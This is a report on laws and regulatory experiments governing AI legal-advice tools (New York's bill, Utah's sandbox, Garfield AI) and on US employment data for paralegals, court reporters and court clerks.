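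New York's legislature has considered a broader measure, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), which would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals. Its sponsor compares such a chatbot to a person who pretends to be a doctor and gives advice that makes someone ill (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*).

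The bill's text goes further than that comparison. According to the law firm Dechert, it bans "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop an unlicensed person from giving, and it would let users sue directly. A chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer might still break that rule. Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. Court clerks also struggle to separate information from advice, but a company facing lawsuits would have a stronger reason to make its chatbot refuse borderline questions. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

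### Protection for clients or for lawyers

The consumer-protection case for licensing is that people often cannot judge legal advice until it is too late. DoNotPay's subscribers had no way to know that nobody had tested its documents. The Indiana homeowners who relied on invented cases lost their appeal. A licensed lawyer owes duties to the client and can be disciplined, whereas a chatbot user has a contract written by the vendor. Bad advice also costs other people money, since opponents must answer hopeless motions and courts must read them. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants. Such software makes mistakes, but even a rough figure suggests that AI use in these filings is no longer marginal.

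Critics answer that licensing mainly protects lawyers from competition. In a 1981 survey of state enforcement, the legal scholar Deborah Rhode found that only about 2% of the inquiries and complaints came from customers and involved a specific injury. The survey is old, and injured customers may not know where to complain, but the finding suggests that public harm does not drive enforcement. Licensing also does nothing for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got little or no help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, argues that vague rules on legal practice are a significant obstacle to tools that could help.

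Some of the officials who acted against DoNotPay shared this concern. Ferguson doubted that enforcing "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which FTC chair Lina Khan joined, Holyoak (2024) wrote that the settlement should not discourage cheaper alternatives to lawyers.

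Whether a chatbot helps a user depends largely on what the user would do without it. A tenant who would otherwise miss the deadline to answer an eviction claim may gain from an imperfect draft. According to Nippon, Dela Torre already had correct advice and the chatbot persuaded her to ignore it. A blanket ban would treat both cases the same way. The FTC's approach allows useful products and punishes false advertising, but it offers little to an opposing party like Nippon, which is not complaining that it was misled about ChatGPT's quality.

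### Licensing experiments in the US and England

Arizona, Utah and Colorado have loosened their rules in different ways. Since 2021 Arizona has allowed people who are not lawyers to own law firms and share in their fees. These firms, called alternative business structures, must each have a lawyer responsible for compliance. Arizona also licenses legal paraprofessionals, who may advise clients and appear in court without a supervising lawyer in limited areas such as family law. Neither licence lets software practise law on its own. A technology company can own an Arizona law firm, but the firm's lawyers still answer for the work.

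In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory "sandbox" that lets approved businesses offer services the usual rules forbid. An office monitors these businesses for harm. Applicants can propose software that gives legal advice with or without a lawyer's involvement, and the state treats software without a lawyer as riskier. The sandbox could produce better evidence than a ban, because participants must report on their services and on complaints.

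Colorado's lawyer regulator has chosen not to prosecute some developers of legal-help tools. Its September 2025 policy, which the ABA Journal calls the first of its kind, gives low priority to unauthorized-practice cases against such developers. Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026) lists actual or potential harm to consumers among the factors the office weighs. This approach is cheaper than a sandbox but gives developers less certainty because it does not license them. IAALS and the Duke Center on Law & Tech's *Non-Prosecution Policy Toolkit* (2026) is meant to help regulators elsewhere consider the same approach. Colorado's legislature has meanwhile moved away from Arizona's model. Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a bill restricting the payment of legal fees to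 nonlawyers, with exceptions such as employees' wages.

In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that provides its services mainly through software. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to the documents for a hearing. The authorisation came with limits:

- The system does not propose case law, where the regulator saw a high risk of hallucination.
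- It takes no step without the client's approval.
- Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces.

The founders planned to check every document at first and only a sample later. The High Court's ruling in *Mazur*, four months after the authorisation, might have made that plan risky if judges had treated software like an unqualified clerk. The appeal ruling makes the plan safer. Before the appeal succeeded, the regulator had already told the court that a solicitor need not see every document in simple debt claims if the firm has rigorous controls.

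Garfield comes closer than any of the American schemes to replacing a paralegal outright, because it drafts claims that clerks in debt-recovery firms have traditionally drafted. But many businesses never hire a firm to pursue a £1,500 invoice, because the winner of an English small claim can rarely recover a lawyer's fees from the loser. For them, Garfield replaces paperwork they would have done themselves or lets them pursue a debt they would have written off.

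## Employment of legal and court support staff

US employment figures do not yet show AI replacing paralegals, court reporters or court clerks. Employers have added paralegals quickly. Court reporting shrank well before most of the recent advances in AI, and courts now struggle to recruit reporters. Many courts are also short of clerks, and some have less money for other expenses.

### Official figures and projections

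The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its latest pay figures in August 2026. The job projections below start from 2024 for paralegals and court reporters and from 2025 for clerks. The clerk projections come from the bureau's *Information Clerks* and also cover clerks in town halls and licensing offices.

| | Paralegals | Court reporters and captioners | Court, municipal and license clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
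| Median pay, May 2025 | $62,890 | $72,420 | $48,700 |
| Jobs at the start | 376,200 | 17,700 | 187,000 |
| Jobs ten years later | 376,800 | 17,700 | 193,300 |
| Change | +600 (0%) | 0 | +6,300 (3%) |

Although the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects no change in the number of paralegals, it expects 39,300 openings a year, almost all to replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers left a quarter of those openings unfilled, the number of paralegals would fall by about 2.6% a year, or almost a quarter in ten years, without any layoffs. News about layoffs is therefore a poor guide to whether AI is replacing paralegals.

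In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes that technology and productivity will advance much as they have in the past. It adjusts its projections for a new technology only where the evidence is convincing, and legal services is one of the areas where it made most of its AI adjustments. The agency accepts that recent developments could speed up progress, so the projections mainly describe what would happen if AI spread through offices as earlier software did.

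The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also begun to sort occupations by how much of their work AI could do or already does. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that high exposure is not a forecast of job losses. Three of its five data sources assume AI no more capable than in mid-2023. All five treat a job as a set of independent tasks and ignore bottlenecks, which matter a great deal in court work. Even if software did nine-tenths of a court reporter's tasks, the transcript would still be unofficial until someone certified it.

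### Paralegals and the forecasts of automation

The best-known forecast for paralegals dates from 2013, when the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne began circulating estimates of how likely computers were to automate each occupation. AI Job Watch, a website that rates jobs by risk, lists their figure for paralegals as 94%. Athens Technical College's *Paralegal Studies* reprints an official projection that paralegal jobs would instead grow 15%, from 285,600 in 2016 to about 328,000 in 2026. Employment had already passed that projection by 2024, when there were 376,200 paralegal jobs.

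A separate official survey counts employees only and leaves out the self-employed. Its 2023 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary* and Wagedex's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners Salary* reproduce those for 2025. The oldest, from a national table reprinted by the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions, appear to date from 2016:

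| Employees | 2016 | May 2023 | May 2025 | Change since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 277,310 | 354,890 | 392,880 | +42% |
| Court reporters | 17,700 | 12,390 | 12,870 | −27% |

The 2025 count of paralegals is higher than the official projection for 2034. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, without a firm date, so this growth doesn't strictly refute them. But it shows that a high automation score can be a very bad guide to employment over the following decade.

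The official projection of ten-year growth in paralegal employment fell from 15% in the 2016 edition to 1.2% in the 2023 edition and almost zero in the 2024 edition. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, expect AI to affect paralegals more than any other legal occupation, because lawyers will still have to review AI's output and advise clients. They also cite a 2023 estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks.

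The figures have two weaknesses as evidence about current AI. The latest count is from May 2025, before any of the agents that led the legal benchmarks in late 2026, and the survey pools about three years of responses, so a sudden drop in hiring would appear late. Employers added 38,000 paralegals but did not have to raise pay much. Paralegals' median hourly pay rose only 3.2% in the two years to May 2025, from $29.31 to $30.24, while median annual pay across all occupations rose 3.0% in the second year alone. Employers may have hired more junior people, or AI may have made routine skills less valuable, but the averages don't show which.

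Job advertisements provide some evidence that duties are changing. UPCEA and Lightcast's *Jobs of the Future and the Present* (2024), a briefing on five legal occupations, compared a year of postings with the previous year's and found AI and machine learning among the ten fastest-growing and emerging skills. That finding is more than two years old, and employers can list a skill that isn't central to the job. Still, it is consistent with firms wanting paralegals who can use AI software.

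Two large international law firms, Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie, have reportedly linked cuts in support staff partly to AI. These announcements are weak evidence about paralegals in particular, because a law firm's support staff also includes people in marketing, finance, technology and human resources. A firm that is also moving work to cheaper offices, or has too little work, may prefer to emphasize AI because it sounds like progress. Attributing the cuts to AI would require knowing which posts each firm removed, what the people in them did and whether software now does that work.

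Some support jobs seem more exposed than others. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives an official projection that the number of legal secretaries will fall 6%, from 156,300 in 2024 to 147,300 in 2034. A firm could therefore cut its support staff and hire more paralegals in the same year.

### The shortage of court reporters

Court reporting, by contrast, cannot replace the people who retire, according to *The Job That AI Was Supposed to Kill Needs More Humans* (Pohle, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from June. The report cites an industry council's estimate that the number of US court reporters fell 21% in a decade, to fewer than 23,000. The official figure is much lower, at 17,700 jobs, while Data USA counts 23,550 people in 2024, with an average age of 49.3. The totals probably differ because each source defines the job differently, but the council's estimate and the official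 survey both show a long decline.

AI is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in court reporter employment. In the official survey, the number of employed reporters fell 30% between 2016 and 2023, when speech recognition was much less accurate than it is now. It has since risen by 480, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error. The government has also reclassified the job since 2016, so the size of the fall is approximate.

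Retirements and long training explain the decline better. Pohle reports that nearly half of California's active licences are at least 30 years old. New reporters take years to train. Jayne Williams, a student in Iowa, was three years into her training and practised at least 18 hours a week, but still had to pass her final speed test. Texas and the national exam both require 95% accuracy at 225 words a minute.

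Pohle reports that too few students complete the training but gives no drop-out rate, which would help show whether the main obstacle is the test or a lack of applicants. If most students fail at the last speed, changing the exam could produce more reporters quickly. Allie Hall, who runs a programme with about 800 students, suggests testing beginners at speeds that vary between 180 and 225 words a minute, since many reporters now have an audio backup. Voice writing is another quick way to qualify, and one reporter in Louisiana did so after ten months.

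The shortage has pushed up pay. Court reporters' median pay rose 7.6% in the year to May 2025, two and a half times the rise for all occupations. Williams expects a base salary of $63,000 in the Iowa courts, and page fees can take a reporter's income above $100,000. HKS Student Policy Review's *An Unrecorded Crisis in California’s Courts Must Be Fixed*, an opinion piece by a former court employee, puts median pay in California's courts at over $200,000. The official survey's median for the state is $116,020, and the larger figure probably includes benefits. The piece also reports that California's courts are still losing more reporters than they hire, partly to better-paid private work.

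The shortage is good protection for reporters who already have a licence, because a court that can't fill its vacancies is unlikely to dismiss the reporters it has and may offer them bonuses to stay. But it also gives courts a reason to stop depending on reporters, as it did in California, where the alternative was often no record at all. North Dakota phased out stenographers in 2026 and now records every proceeding. Its court administrator cited both the shortage and the price of transcripts as reasons. People there paid hundreds of dollars for a stenographer's transcript, compared with $10 for an electronic recording. A person who needs a transcript may still have to pay someone to type it from the recording, but many people only want to hear what happened.

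A court that has bought recording equipment and trained staff to run it has little reason to return to stenography, even if more stenographers qualify later. Those who run the equipment and certify the result, often called digital reporters, can train in weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people who use digital recording devices in the same occupation as stenographers, so official statistics may barely show the change. The projected total of 17,700 for 2034 could prove exactly right even if most stenographers had left the occupation by then.

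### Court clerks and the 2026 survey

The official job outlook is better for court clerks than for office workers as a whole. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative jobs to fall 4.0% by 2035, partly because of AI, and file clerk jobs to fall 16%. It expects jobs for court, municipal and license clerks to grow 3%, because local governments will still need people to prepare court dockets, draft agendas and issue permits. Software already does much of the docketing in some counties, so that reasoning may not hold for ten years.

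The number of court clerks could also fall while the combined category grows. If a third of the clerks in the category worked in courts, and their number dropped 10% while the number of other clerks grew 10%, the total would still rise by about 3%.

The best recent evidence from inside the courts is Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey conducted with the National Center for State Courts. It covers 116 judges, clerks, administrators and other staff of state, county and municipal courts, along with two focus groups. Of the respondents, 59% had experienced staff shortages in the past year, slightly fewer than in the previous survey. Among those who had experienced shortages, 72% expected a shortage of clerks in the coming year, which is about 49 people, or 42% of the whole sample. The sample is small, and Thomson Reuters sells software to courts.

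Funding cuts can also reduce court staff. A quarter of respondents said that resources other than staff had fallen over two years, while 15% said they had risen. One judge said, "I no longer have a clerk due to funding issues", and now uses AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare cases with the law. The funding problem came before the software, but a record of only the vacant post and the new software might be misread as evidence that AI had replaced the clerk. The software may still make the cut permanent, because the judge has found a way to manage without a clerk.

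Most courts have barely started to use AI officially. Just over 10% of survey respondents said their court had built AI into its operations, and another 17% said their court planned to within a year. Most respondents already used AI themselves, usually public tools such as ChatGPT, but only 39% said their court offered training. Few named widespread job losses as their biggest worry, and they were more concerned about staff losing their skills.

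Respondents expected AI to save them an average of three hours a week in 2026 and more than nine within five years. These figures are users' guesses. In a 40-hour week, saving three hours each for 13 employees would free about as much time as one full-time job, and at nine hours each it would take fewer than five employees. NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment* presents the extra time as an opportunity for planning and substantive legal work, but a court could just as easily use it to leave vacancies unfilled.

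AI is also adding to clerks' work. Almost two-thirds of respondents said they were seeing more AI-written filings from people without lawyers, and 35% said AI had made filings longer or less consistent. Clerks have to handle these filings and answer the questions that come with them. Staff in clerks' offices already rank answering questions as the most labour-intensive part of processing cases.

### How to tell an AI effect from other causes

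A fall in the number of employees can have several causes, and they should leave different traces:

| Cause | Advertised posts | Pay | Waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software does more of the work | Fewer | Flat or falling | Stable or shorter |
| Budget cuts | Fewer | Flat | Longer |
| Retirement and too few trainees | Many, but hard to fill | Rising | Longer |

Court reporting fits the last row because pay is rising and courts can't find candidates. Clerk employment shows signs of both a recruitment problem and tight budgets. Paralegals do not fit any row because their numbers have grown.

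These patterns can overlap, so a convincing test would compare similar offices. Suppose two counties each have 100 clerks and face the same budget cut and wave of retirements, but only one installs docketing software. If that county has 91 clerks two years later and the other has 95, the software may account for four of the nine lost posts. The comparison works only if each clerk handled more filings without more errors or delays. Otherwise the county has accepted worse service. Caseloads also matter, because fewer cases need fewer clerks with or without AI. State courts had 27% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2012, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute.

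For a law firm, the equivalent data would be paralegal hours per case, the number of cases, and whether each departure was a layoff, a resignation or a retirement that the firm chose not to replace. Firms have most of this in their billing and payroll systems, but none appears to have published it in a form that links the changes to the date the firm adopted AI.

### The case that rules only delay replacement

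Those who expect replacement can argue that the law requires a lawyer to answer for a filing and an authorised person to certify a transcript, but does not set how many people must work on either. As software improves, one person can sign for more output. The rules also change when following them becomes too expensive. Congress opened the federal courts to audio recording in 1982, and North Dakota no longer uses stenographers.

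Technology has sometimes cut jobs faster than official forecasters expected. Machovec and colleagues recall that the agency projected a 23.6% fall in photo-processing jobs between 2004 and 2014, when digital cameras were spreading, but the actual fall was 67%. They also report that in the 2010s the agency decided against lowering its forecast for truck drivers to account for self-driving vehicles, partly because it expected regulation and safety concerns to slow their adoption. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023, so rules can evidently hold back a technology for a decade.

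The employment figures for the three legal jobs support only part of the argument. The number of court reporters fell by more than a quarter even though they have the strongest legal protection, so requiring a certificate doesn't preserve jobs. Paralegals have the weakest protection because no rule requires a person to write the first draft. If rules were the main thing holding back replacement, paralegals should have been replaced first. Instead, employers have hired over 100,000 more of them since 2016. Until recently, the software's limits and the effort of checking its work probably protected paralegals more than the rules did, but both protections weaken as the software improves.

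### The case that cheaper legal work creates jobs

The opposing argument is that much legal work goes undone because it costs too much. If AI makes a claim or a contract cheaper, more people will pay for one, and somebody has to check each draft. Machovec and colleagues projected growth for lawyers partly because they expect lower costs for clients and continued demand for legal services. The rise in paralegal employment fits this argument, but it began long before language models and could have other causes, such as firms giving paralegals work that junior lawyers used to do.

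Demand would have to grow a great deal, though. In the earlier invented example, a paralegal who checks an AI draft instead of writing one spends three hours on a case rather than six, which cuts the cost of the work by 27%, from $660 to $480. Even if the firm passed the whole saving on to its clients, it would need twice as many cases to keep the same number of paralegals employed. Demand for debt recovery might grow that much, because many small businesses now write off unpaid invoices. Demand for help with disputes over burnt ovens would not, since the number of ovens that catch fire does not depend on legal fees.

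More checking also creates jobs only if someone pays for it. A law firm can charge a client for a paralegal's review. A clerk's office that receives longer, AI-written filings from people without lawyers has more to check, but the state or county sets its budget. The survey suggests that many courts already have this extra work, and that it has fallen mostly on clerks' offices that were already short of staff.
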